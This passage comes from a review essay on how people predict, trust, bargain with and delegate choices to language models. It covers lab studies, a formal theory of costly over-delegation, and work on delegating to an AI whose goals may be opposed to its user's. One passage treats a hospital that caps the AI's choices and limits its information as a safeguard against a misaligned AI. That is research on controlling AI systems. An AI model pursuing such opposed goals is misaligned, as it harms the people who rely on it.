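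In another part of the experiment, participants didn't know whether their partner or ChatGPT had chosen. They behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. They delegated 41% of their own decisions to ChatGPT, compared with 38% when their partner would know. They were least willing to delegate in the stag hunt. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that they didn't want to risk ChatGPT failing to cooperate.

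People had little success recognising ChatGPT's choices. Another 647 people saw a human decision and a ChatGPT decision side by side and earned a bonus for picking out ChatGPT's. They did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time, and worse than chance in the coordination game. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be more technical, so when people also saw a written reason for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. In most of the games, people treated ChatGPT differently from a person even though they couldn't tell the two apart from the decisions alone.

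An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), estimated that if two people treated each other as they treated ChatGPT, their average payoff would fall by 6%, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. When ChatGPT took part, however, its cooperation and generosity raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game. Most of the gain in the first two games went to the person playing against it.

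People might trust a model more if they knew what it had been told to do. Dvorak and colleagues had some participants answer seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and told ChatGPT to act like a person with those answers. This didn't change how others treated ChatGPT. Livingston, Rankich and Shen (2024), in *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*, planned a more direct test with 360 people. Each would play three trust games with ChatGPT, which would be told to be self-interested in one, told to be fair in another and given neither instruction in the third. The study's registry entry lists no results.

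### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tests a much newer model, GPT-5.4. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds of a game in which they bargained over how to split 100 points. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and a second group bargained with GPT-5.4. A third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the points the model earned could determine another participant's pay.

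In each round, the first player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, the second player makes a counteroffer. If the first player rejects that, the first player makes a final offer. Each extra stage cuts the value of the first player's points to 60% of its previous level and the value of the second player's to 40%.

Selfish players would reason backwards from the last stage, where the first player could keep almost all 100 points, by then worth 36 to that player. To get agreement in the middle stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first player. The second player would keep the other 40, worth 16 to them, so an opening offer of 16 should be enough.

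Nearly everyone offered far more. The average opening offer was 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. Of the 130 opening offers in each group, 27 of those to a person and 9 of those to GPT-5.4 were even splits. The average offer to GPT-5.4 was almost the same, 38.3, when its points could go to someone else.

Before playing, the participants also predicted the average opening offers of people and of GPT-5.4, and the two predictions did not differ significantly. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, which was less than participants had expected. They therefore didn't expect a coldly rational opponent, which would have offered about 16.

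These predictions are direct evidence of what people expect from an opponent, but each group was small, and participants' pay depended on the bargaining, not on how accurate their predictions were. Participants also predicted what GPT-5.4 would offer, whereas a player deciding how much to offer needs to know what it would accept.

The lower offers to GPT-5.4 could therefore reflect strategy as well as weaker concern. When Fu and colleagues tested the model separately, it accepted 62% of offers of 30 points, 84% of offers of 34 and 98% of offers of 38. After a rejection, it usually proposed giving the first player 60 points, which were then worth 36. Given these responses, the three offers would earn the first player about 57, 61 and 61.5 points on average. The participants' average offer of 38 was close to what a selfish player who knew how the model responds would choose. Offers also fell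 by about a point a round, whether the opponent was a person or GPT-5.4, so participants may have been learning how little they could offer.

Participants who received offers accepted 85% of those below 50 points from people and 86% from GPT-5.4. But in the last five rounds, after adjusting for the size of the offer, they were more willing to accept low offers from GPT-5.4 than from people. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with it. When GPT-5.4's points could go to another participant, so that rejecting its offer could deprive that person of points, they accepted 98% of its low offers.

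### Do people hold models to a different standard?

People may also play differently against models because they think different rules apply. Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments on what people consider appropriate. In their dictator game, described earlier, participants judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when a model chose on a person's behalf than when the person chose. The drop was larger for splits that favoured the model's user than for those that favoured the recipient. Nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model was choosing as when the person was.

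In the other experiment, run in October 2025, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They judged rejecting a low offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a model made the offer. They found it more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 to 10 out of 10 from a model than from a person, perhaps because they objected to a model giving away most of its user's money. They were also as willing to let a model reject an offer on someone's behalf as to let the person reject it.

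These norms are consistent with the similar acceptance rates in Osaka, but they don't explain why people offered GPT-5.4 less. Niszczota and Antoniou asked how a model should divide money and when someone may reject its offer, but they didn't ask how much a person should offer a model.

### Do people expect human-like assistants but rational opponents?

The experiments differ in much more than whether the model is an assistant or an opponent.

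| Study | Model and role | Participants | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o, unnamed, choosing for a user | 300 US adults, January 2025 | Paid predictions | Predictions close to human choices |
| Barak and Costa-Gomes | GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, as opponents | 72 students, April 2024 | Guesses against models, stated reasons | Lower guesses, more zeros |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT (January 2023), choosing for the partner | 2,905 UK adults | Choices in five games, questionnaire | Less trust and cooperation |
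| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, as opponent | 78 participants in Osaka, March 2026 | Unpaid predictions, offers and responses | Similar predictions for people and model, lower offers to model |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Unnamed model, choosing for a person | 2,658 UK and US adults, autumn 2025 | Paid ratings of appropriateness | Model's splits less appropriate |

The apparent conflict comes mainly from the beauty contests, and it is smaller than the title of Barak and Costa-Gomes' paper suggests. Most of their students did not choose zero against the models, and their average guess implies that they expected the models to choose about 40. In the study by He and colleagues, participants' predictions for GPT-4o averaged 48.6. That average could also include a minority who expected perfect reasoning and predicted zero. If 15% had done so, the others would have averaged about 57 (48.6 divided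 by 0.85), which is still fairly close to the human average of 51. Both results are compatible with most people expecting roughly human play and a few expecting the textbook solution.

The Osaka predictions also count against a simple division between assistants and opponents. Participants knew that GPT-5.4 was their opponent, yet they expected it to make much the same offers as people. Their own offers still differed. This suggests that some of the conflict comes from comparing people's predictions with their play, which also depends on concern for the other side, strategy and learning.

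Still, the model's role may affect what people expect of it. They may imagine that an assistant adopts its user's tastes, while an opponent tries to win. None of these experiments asked the same people to predict the same model's choice in both roles. Dvorak and colleagues came closest to combining the roles by having ChatGPT act for one person and against another, but they didn't ask participants to predict its choices.

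Other explanations are also possible. Barak and Costa-Gomes named two well-known models and called them advanced, while He and colleagues described an unnamed chatbot, so the description alone could have led some students to expect better reasoning. Most of the students also studied quantitative subjects and had just played several versions of the game, so they may have found it easier to see that the solution is zero and to expect a model to choose it. Varying the description and the order of play while keeping the model the same would test these explanations.

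## Can a model be made to choose as a given person would, and can that person tell?

A model with no information about its users has to make the same choice for a cautious investor as for a gambler. Users can provide that information by describing what they want or by giving the model examples of their past decisions. A developer can also train a preference into the model.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices as ways to guide an AI agent. Between February and April 2026, 267 adults in the United States answered 13 questions, each a choice between two lotteries. With those choices still in view, each person wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. Ellis and Huang set up two agents per person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which reasoned before it answered. One agent received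 only the instruction and the other only the 13 choices. Both agents and the participant answered 13 new questions of a similar kind.

Participants had a reason to write carefully, because a lottery chosen by one of the agents could determine their bonus. The bonus depended on what the lottery paid, not on whether the agent's choices matched theirs, so they gained nothing by switching to a rule that was easier to describe. They also didn't know that their answers to the new questions would be used to score the agents.

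| Source of the prediction | Match with participants' new choices |
|---|---|
| Claude with no personal information | 65% |
| Claude with the participant's instruction | 71% |
| Claude with an instruction that Claude wrote from the participant's choices | 73% |
| Claude with the participant's past choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the past choices | 75% |

Guessing at random would match 50% of the choices. Claude did 15 points better than that without any information about the participant, and seeing 13 of their decisions added only 9 more. On the two new questions where one lottery was plainly better, the agent given the instruction matched 95% of choices and the agent given past choices matched 99%. On the other eleven, both matched about two-thirds or slightly more.

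The difference between giving Claude past choices and giving it instructions is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between Claude with past choices and the economic model, a standard formula, could easily be due to chance, so Claude learned about as much from the 13 choices as the formula did.

### How much two choices reveal

Even two well-chosen past choices can reveal a good deal about a person's taste for risk, as the economic model illustrates. The model values a prize of x dollars at

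x^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where ρ here stands for risk aversion, not for the slope that measures self-projection. Someone with a ρ of zero cares only about the average payoff.

One question was a choice between $2 for certain and an even chance of $5. By this formula, the two are equally good when ρ is about 0.24, so a person who takes the $2 has a ρ above that. Another question was a choice between a fairly safe lottery (a 25% chance of $3.85, otherwise $1.90) and a riskier one with a higher average (an even chance of $4.70 or $0.80). These are equally good when ρ is about 0.53. Someone who takes the $2 in the first question and the riskier lottery in the second therefore has a ρ between 0.24 and 0.53.

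Most participants had an estimated ρ in a narrow range, between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.34 among them. An instruction such as "play it safe unless the risk is worth it" fits almost any ρ above zero, because it leaves out how much extra money makes a risk worth taking. The choice of questions matters, though, because nearly everyone gives the same answer to an easy question, and that answer reveals almost nothing about the person.

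### Why instructions fell short

The participants' instructions described even the choices they had just made poorly. Ellis and Huang used the instructions to predict the 13 choices that participants could see while writing, and the predictions matched only 70% of them. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices matched 80% of those choices and 73% of the new ones. The choices therefore contained useful information that participants had left out of their instructions.

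Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Participants wrote more often about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more often about "expected value". When a participant's instruction was closer in meaning to Claude's, that participant's two agents tended to differ less in accuracy.

Claude was writing for another copy of Claude, which may have made its instructions easier to apply. The comparison also leaves out some of the worst human instructions, because Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions contained no useful information (one wrote "select A"). Ordinary users write instructions like that too. Ellis and Huang excluded another 23 people who had pasted text into the box, possibly from a chatbot.

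Outside the laboratory, an instruction can also omit something the user never thought of. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. People who expect a model to share their preferences may see even less need to spell them out.

A model can learn more about what a person wants by asking questions. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for agents that traded real goods on the employees' behalf. Ellis and Huang didn't test interviews, so their 71% applies to instructions that people write once and without help.

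### The people who are hardest to match

Some people's choices don't fit any single level of risk aversion. In one of Ellis and Huang's questions, participants chose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. Another question divided both probabilities by four, so participants chose between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4.

Someone who takes a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4 values $3 at more than 80% of the value of $4. Dividing both sides by four gives 25% of the value of $3 as more than 20% of the value of $4, so this person should also choose a 25% chance of $3 over a 20% chance of $4. Many people instead switch to the $4, which economists call the common ratio effect. In the formula above, taking the certain $3 implies a ρ above 0.22, and taking the 20% chance of $4 implies a ρ below 0.22. An agent that uses a single ρ for both questions must therefore mispredict one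 of the two choices made by a person who switches.

Each participant could show up to four reversals of this or a closely related kind. A quarter showed none, and 23% showed three or four. For people with no reversals, the estimated match was 78% with past choices and 77% with instructions. For people with all four, it was 67% and 61%.

Some of this decline may come from carelessness. Careless answers can produce reversals too, and neither instructions nor past choices can predict those.

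Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in place of Claude. It matched 72% of choices when given instructions and 74% when given past choices. The advantage of past choices was again largest for people with many reversals, at about 10 points for those with all four. For people with none, instructions did at least as well.

### Did people know which agent was better?

Participants chose which agent would act for them before they saw the new questions, and 61% picked the one that had been given their past choices. At the end, they guessed how many of their 13 new choices each agent had matched and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Most had acted on their beliefs, since 82% had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

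The beliefs were often wrong. Among participants for whom one agent did better, 56% had picked that agent, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.133). Participants who picked the agent given their instruction expected it to match more of their choices than the other agent, but on average it matched fewer. Those who picked the agent given their past choices correctly expected it to match more, but greatly overestimated the difference. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

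The 56% is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because 13 questions are too few to establish which agent suits a person better. The two agents disagreed on only 26% of the questions, or about three per participant. On those, the agent with past choices was right about 56% of the time. With that chance of being right on each of three questions, it would score higher than the other agent 59% of the time. A participant who knew that this agent was better on average, and always picked it, would therefore have done little better than the participants did.

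The guesses are more informative because they show that people's beliefs were wrong on average, not just that some individuals were unlucky. When participants explained their decision, 76% mentioned the AI's abilities and only 49% mentioned their own ability to communicate what they wanted. Participants who relied on their instruction had also written worse instructions, on average, than those who didn't.

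### The same goal in different words

The lottery experiment can't fully separate differences in what people want from differences in how well they express it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each deal had $4,000 to divide. At a price of $19,000, the seller gained $1,000 and the buyer $3,000. Without a deal, neither gained anything.

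Each participant instructed one agent to buy and another to sell, and earned a bonus that rose with the two agents' average gain. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions. Their tastes should matter little, because everyone was trying to maximize the same average gain. If agents were neutral tools, some people's agents should have done better than others' only because the model's replies vary randomly.

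Results instead depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The writers' characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Switching to better models made little difference.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves. According to Bronevetsky's notes (2026) on a talk by Imas, human pairs most often split the gain equally, and the gap between men's and women's results reversed when agents negotiated for them. A person's record as a negotiator may therefore be a poor guide to how well their agent will do.

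Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", but this skill may not explain all of the differences. Someone who dislikes hard bargaining may write a softer instruction even when a tougher one would pay more. The agent would then be acting on a preference that the experiment treats as absent.

### Training a preference into the model

A developer can avoid the problem of wording by changing the model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. In their sequential prisoner's dilemmas, where the second player sees the first player's move, the original model cooperated as first player 97% of the time, while people in an earlier experiment did so 30% of the time.

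They first tried telling GPT-4o either that it was purely self-interested or that it balanced its own interest against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Under both instructions, it still cooperated at high rates and responded too little to changes in the payoffs. The instructions contained no formula or weights, so a more exact description might have worked better.

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to these dilemmas. Each solution picked the strategy with the highest value of

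(1 − κ) × own payoff given how others are likely to play + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The self-interested version has a κ of 0. The moral version has a κ of 0.5 and follows Immanuel Kant's idea that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

In one dilemma, each player earns 75 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator earns 10. A player is equally likely to move first or second. Lu and colleagues assumed that other players cooperate 33% of the time when moving first. When moving second, they were assumed to cooperate 28% of the time if the first player cooperated and 11% if the first player defected.

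| Strategy | Average payoff against likely play | Payoff if the other does the same | Value with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43.2 | 30 | 36.6 |
| Cooperate first, then answer in kind | 36.5 | 75 | 55.8 |

The self-interested version compares only the numbers in the first column and defects. The moral version compares those in the last column and cooperates, but it still defects against a player who defects.

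The training also changed choices outside these games. In dilemmas about driverless cars, both versions approved of cars that save the most people. The self-interested version was less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, and the moral version was equally willing either way. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself.

The pricing results cast doubt on whether the moral version had learned the formula. Lu and colleagues had the models set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the price that standard theory predicts for competing sellers, and the moral version charged considerably less. But the formula includes only the seller's own profit, and two sellers earn more if both charge somewhat more than the competitive price, so a seller with a κ of 0.5 should charge more than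 the self-interested one. Training may instead have given the model a more general tendency to act in ways people consider moral, such as not overcharging customers.

Neither version represents a real person. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that people have a κ of about 0.10 and some dislike of inequality. Both training formulas leave out the dislike of inequality. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning for risk aversion came close to its numerical targets, so developers can train a model towards a chosen number. To do this for a user, they would first need that user's number, which again has to come from the user's choices or instructions.

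### Do people want a model that decides as they would?

People may prefer a model that disagrees with them, at least when they ask for advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*) tested this online by measuring the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showing them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

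One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

- The first matched both the decision and the reasons: go, because being there shows you care.
- The second matched only the decision: go, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- The third matched only the reasons: stay home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself.

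Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one that matched their reasons but not their decision, in 31% the one that matched both, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it appeals to what they care about.

However, two of the three advisers always recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. Suppose participants had picked a decision first and then chosen at random between the advisers who recommended it. If 60% had picked the favoured decision, those two advisers would have received 30% each and the third 40%, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. These figures therefore don't establish that matching reasons mattered at all.

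Park and colleagues also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, not from what participants said they would do. Some of the 40% may have wanted a challenge, and others may have agreed with the supposedly opposing advice, since a person can rank caring above achievement and still stay home before an important presentation.

Participants next considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would do. They no longer preferred the adviser that matched only their reasons, and they had no clear favorite. They refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The first and last figures come from the same six tasks, so the adviser's greater control most likely explains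 the difference between them.

### When a person's choices conflict

Suppose someone takes a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4, but then takes a 20% chance of $4 over a 25% chance of $3. An agent acting for them can copy this switch from the safer option to the riskier one, or it can apply one level of risk aversion to both questions, which can't match both choices. If this person would be miserable at losing a certain $3, the switch reflects something they care about and the agent should copy it. If they just didn't think the difference between 20% and 25% was worth working out, they might be better off with an agent that worked it out. The choices are identical in both cases, so a match rate can't show which one applies.

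Copying a person's choice can serve them badly when the choice was a mistake. One of Ellis and Huang's easy questions offered a lottery paying $3 or $1 and another paying $4 or $2, and the second also had better odds of its larger prize. A participant who clicked on the first by mistake would want an agent to choose the second.

A user's instruction can also conflict with their choices. Suppose someone asks for the highest average payoff but takes the certain $3 over the 80% chance of $4, which averages $3.20. Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the instruction and the past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 66% of the time, and it matched fewer new choices than it did with past choices alone. GPT-5.4 followed the past choices more often and matched new choices as well as it had with past choices alone. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's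 training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals.

Claude handled the conflict worse by match rate. But a person who reviews 13 of their own decisions and then writes a rule may be describing how they would like to choose from now on. Participants still often departed from their rules on the new questions, which they answered after writing the rules, and this counts against that reading. Ellis and Huang didn't ask participants whether they stood by the rule or the choice.

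Ellis and Huang studied risk partly because it avoids some known reasons why people say one thing and do another. They expect statements and choices to differ more when an immediate reward is tempting or when people want to look good. If someone resolves to save but always takes the earlier payment, an agent that followed their instruction would save, while one that learned from their choices would keep taking the early money. With sharing, the instruction might be less reliable than the choices, because writing that you are generous is easier than giving money away. An agent could ask the user which to follow, but that would take up some of the time they hoped to save by delegating.

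## What does misjudging a model's choices cost people who delegate to it?

A wrong belief about a model does harm only when someone acts on it. To work out how much harm that could do, He and colleagues developed a small mathematical theory in which a busy user can study a decision, fall back on a habit or delegate the decision to the model.

Suppose a charity asks a user for a donation. The user knows roughly how much charities differ, but would have to read this one's accounts to find out how good it is. Let ω be how much more a typical, fully informed person would give to this charity than to an average one, and let θ be how much more the user would give than a typical person with the same information. The user's ideal gift is then ω + θ, measured relative to the typical gift to an average charity. The user knows θ but not ω, which has mean zero and variance V.

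Missing the ideal gift costs the user the square of the distance, so missing by $20 is four times as bad as missing by $10. The user has three options:

- Give their usual amount, θ, without looking into the charity. This misses the ideal by ω, so the average loss is V.
- Study the charity, at a cost of c in time and attention. If this reveals ω exactly, the gift is ideal and the only loss is c. If it gives a noisy estimate whose error has variance N, the average loss is c + NV/(N + V).
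- Let a language model decide. The model knows ω but not θ, so it gives ω + b(ω), where b(ω) is its bias. This misses the ideal by b(ω) − θ.

Users decide by the loss they expect from delegating, which can differ from the true one. In the theory, the user expects the model to give ω + r × b(ω) + ρθ. As before, r is the share of the bias that people anticipate, and ρ is how strongly they expect the model to share their own tastes. They therefore expect it to miss by r × b(ω) − (1 − ρ)θ. Squaring this and averaging over problems gives

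r²B + (1 − ρ)²θ² − 2r(1 − ρ)θ × average bias

where B is the average squared bias. If the model's biases cancel out over many problems, the last term disappears, and the user delegates when

r²B + (1 − ρ)²θ² < the smaller of V and c + NV/(N + V)

The first term on the left is the loss the user expects because the model differs from a typical person. The second is the loss they expect because the model lacks information about their tastes. The right-hand side is the cost of their best alternative.

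The true loss from delegating is B + θ². An r below 1 or a ρ above 0 makes users expect a smaller loss, so in this version of the theory they can delegate too much but never too little. Because r is squared, a user with an r of 0.2, about the highest value estimated from the experiment, counts only 4% of the loss that the model's bias will cause.

### A better model can leave its user worse off

In the examples that follow, V is 1 and studying a problem reveals ω exactly. One user has typical tastes (θ = 0) and anticipates half of any bias (r = 0.5). One model always gives 2.1 units too much and another always gives 1.9 too much. The last term of the formula is zero because θ is zero, even though these biases don't cancel out.

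| Model's bias | Loss the user expects | True loss | Loss from giving the usual amount | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 | 1 | Never delegates |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 | 1 | Delegates when studying costs more than 0.90 |

The user badly underestimates the loss from the more biased model, but still expects it to be worse than giving the usual amount, and so avoids it. The less biased model looks just good enough to use. It is better aligned on every problem, yet it leaves the user worse off, because they delegate decisions they would have made better by habit. Someone with correct beliefs would use neither model. He and colleagues point out that a better model could not hurt a user who followed a fixed rule about when to delegate, even a foolish one, because the harm comes from delegating more in response to the improvement.

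The user's average loss depends on how often studying a problem takes a lot of effort. Suppose this effort follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most problems take little effort to study and a few take a great deal. The user then delegates 41% of decisions to the less biased model and loses 1.69 on average, compared with 0.63 when only the more biased model is available. Reducing the bias further helps in this case, but the user remains worse off than with no model until the bias falls to about 0.86.

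The reversal also occurs if the loss is the distance itself rather than its square. The average loss from giving the usual amount would then be 0.80. The user would ignore a model biased by 1.7, because they would expect a loss of 0.85 from using it. They would sometimes use a model biased by 1.5, expecting a loss of 0.75 but actually losing 1.5.

People can also delegate too often to a model that is worth using only some of the time. With squared losses, a bias of 0.8 causes a true loss of 0.64, so delegating makes sense when the effort of studying is greater than 0.64. A user with an r of 0.5 expects a loss of only 0.16. If the effort of studying is 0.3, they delegate to avoid it and lose 0.64.

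### Very unusual tastes can protect a user

Self-projection causes a similar reversal between people. Suppose the model has no bias and always gives what a typical person would, and users have a ρ of 0.4, close to most of the slopes in the experiment. The last two columns of the next table use the same exponential study costs as before.

| User's type (θ) | Loss expected from delegating | True loss from delegating | Average loss with correct beliefs | Average loss with ρ = 0.4 |
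|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.56 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 1.7 | 1.04 | 2.89 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A user of type 1.6 delegates whenever studying costs more than 0.92, and loses 2.56 each time. A user of type 1.7, whose tastes are slightly more unusual, expects to lose 1.04 by delegating and never does it. Users stop delegating once their type exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), or about 1.67. If their beliefs were correct, they would stop at 1, and nobody would be better off for having more unusual tastes.

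Self-projection does almost no harm to people close to the average, because the model suits them nearly as well as they think. If types follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 68% of users are within 1 of the average and delegate somewhat too often. Another 22% are between 1 and 1.67 from the average. They should never delegate but sometimes do, and they bear most of the total loss. The remaining 10% are so far from the average that they correctly never delegate.

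### Which assumptions matter?

The claim that people always delegate too much, and never too little, depends on biases cancelling out. This is plausible for GPT-4o's choices about risk, which differed from people's in both directions, but not for its choices about sharing, which were more generous than people's in every game.

When a model's choices lean in one direction, some people underestimate how well it suits them. On the line fitted to predictions in the 100-token dictator game, someone who would give half expects GPT-4o's choice to differ from their own by about 10 tokens, when the true difference is 1. The same underestimate applies to anyone who would give between about 43 and 77 tokens, and these people would have reason to delegate more than they do. Someone who would give nothing overestimates the match, expecting a difference of 22 tokens when the true difference is 49. For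 sharing decisions, the theory's warning therefore applies mainly to less generous people.

The model in the theory also treats every user alike. He and colleagues suggest reading θ as the part of a person's taste that personalisation leaves unmet. Some part will usually remain unmet because, as Buchanan and Foster note, users can't specify their preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision. Partial personalisation can even harm a user. If it reduced the unmet part of their taste from 1.7 to 1.6, and they still projected 40% of that part onto the model, they would start delegating and end up worse off.

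In the theory, delegation is free. In the example with a bias of 1.9, a fee of 0.1 would raise the expected cost of delegating from 0.90 to just over 1, so the user would stop using the model and be better off. But this fee is not a general remedy, because it would also discourage some sensible uses of well-aligned models.

Finally, the user can't look at the model's proposed gift before deciding, and gets no feedback afterwards. Many real assistants ask for approval before they act, which helps users catch obvious errors, such as a gift several times the usual size. But to judge a less extreme proposal, the user would have to read the accounts, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

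### Could users learn from experience?

A user who never studies the charities can't tell whether one large gift was a mistake, because that charity may have been unusually good. But they can detect a constant bias over many gifts. The user in the first example expects the model to give, on average, 0.95 units more than they would, when its true bias is 1.9. After 16 gifts, the average has a standard error of 0.25, so an excess of 1.9 would be hard to miss. A bias that is positive on some problems and negative on others is harder to detect, because it leaves the average unchanged.

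Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of learning in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. In each round, a simulated learner either delegated or acted alone, then received a payoff. It gradually favoured the option with the better record but still occasionally tried the other. It settled on the right option as long as payoffs didn't vary too much. But this method requires knowing how good each outcome was, which in the charity example again takes study. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error is also less useful for rare, high-stakes decisions.

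People learn how accurate an AI is more slowly than they should, even when feedback is perfect. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with help from a simulated AI. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

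Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Estimates also carried over between tasks that had little in common. A participant who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher.

Learning about a model's preferences should be harder still. Users can check a trip plan against a right answer, but they have no comparable way to check whether a gift was too generous for them. Applying beliefs about the model from one task to another would be risky here too, because GPT-4o's choices were much closer to people's in some problems than in others.

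### Delegating when alignment is in doubt

The users in these examples trust a mistaken forecast, but someone who knows their forecast might be wrong can protect themselves. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out how in *Friend or Foe*. A hospital, for example, might have a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. It gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps and loses 1 for each it harms. The hospital knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI can identify those patients from their records, but its goal may be the same as the hospital's or the exact opposite.

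The hospital weighs the best case against the worst. It can fix the share of each group that gets the treatment and let the AI pick the patients. It can also limit how much the records reveal about who would benefit. Both safeguards work without anyone checking individual decisions.

Suppose four in nine young patients would benefit from treatment, and the hospital lets the AI choose which four in nine to treat, with no limit on its information. An aligned AI picks exactly the patients who would benefit, for a gain of 4/9 per patient in the group, while a misaligned one picks only patients who wouldn't, for a loss of 4/9. Changing the share treated can't improve this trade-off, because any increase in the best-case gain increases the worst-case loss by at least as much. A hospital that gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore do without the AI.

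Limiting the AI's information can change that conclusion. Suppose the hospital removes details from the records until every patient the AI can single out has at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and then treats a sixth of the group. The best case is now a gain of 1/6 and the worst is a loss of 1/18. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the plan is worth 1/36, slightly better than treating nobody. The hospital can keep the details that identify patients who clearly benefit, because they help an aligned AI more than they help a misaligned one.

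Fudenberg and Liang also show that the AI should be relied on first in groups where close to half of the patients would benefit, because limits on information protect best there. If one in ten older patients would benefit, a hospital that grows more cautious stops using the AI for them before it stops using it for young patients.

A limit can also protect a user who doesn't know that their forecast is wrong. In the example with a bias of 1.9, letting the model move the gift by at most 1 unit from the usual amount cuts the true loss from 3.61 to about 1.5. That is still worse than not delegating, and the same limit would also restrict a good model. The worst case in the hospital example is too pessimistic for everyday preferences, because a model that gives away too much isn't choosing the opposite of what its user wants.

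Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an AI with every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Such trust means that, in every possible decision, the person expects the AI's choice to be at least as good for them as any option they could pick themselves. For this to hold, whenever the person would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must prefer it too.

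The proof shows that if the person and the AI would still rank even one pair of options differently, there is a decision where only that pair is at stake, and the person does better to make it themselves. It assumes that the set of possible decisions is rich enough, that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the AI might pick either option when indifferent.

Much less alignment is enough for a particular kind of decision. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding, but he values gains and losses by the square root of their size. If he decides for her, she gains about $23 on average. She would gain about $29 if he also shared her values,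 so his different values cost her about $6, which is less than his information is worth to her. The paper still advises Alice to delegate after adding a $50 fee. On these figures that is a mistake, because the fee exceeds her gain.

The theorem offers little protection against self-projection, because its condition concerns what the person believes about the AI. If someone is convinced that a model always chooses exactly as they would, they fully meet the condition and would let the model decide everything, even though they could be wrong about every choice it makes.

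### Do people delegate too much?

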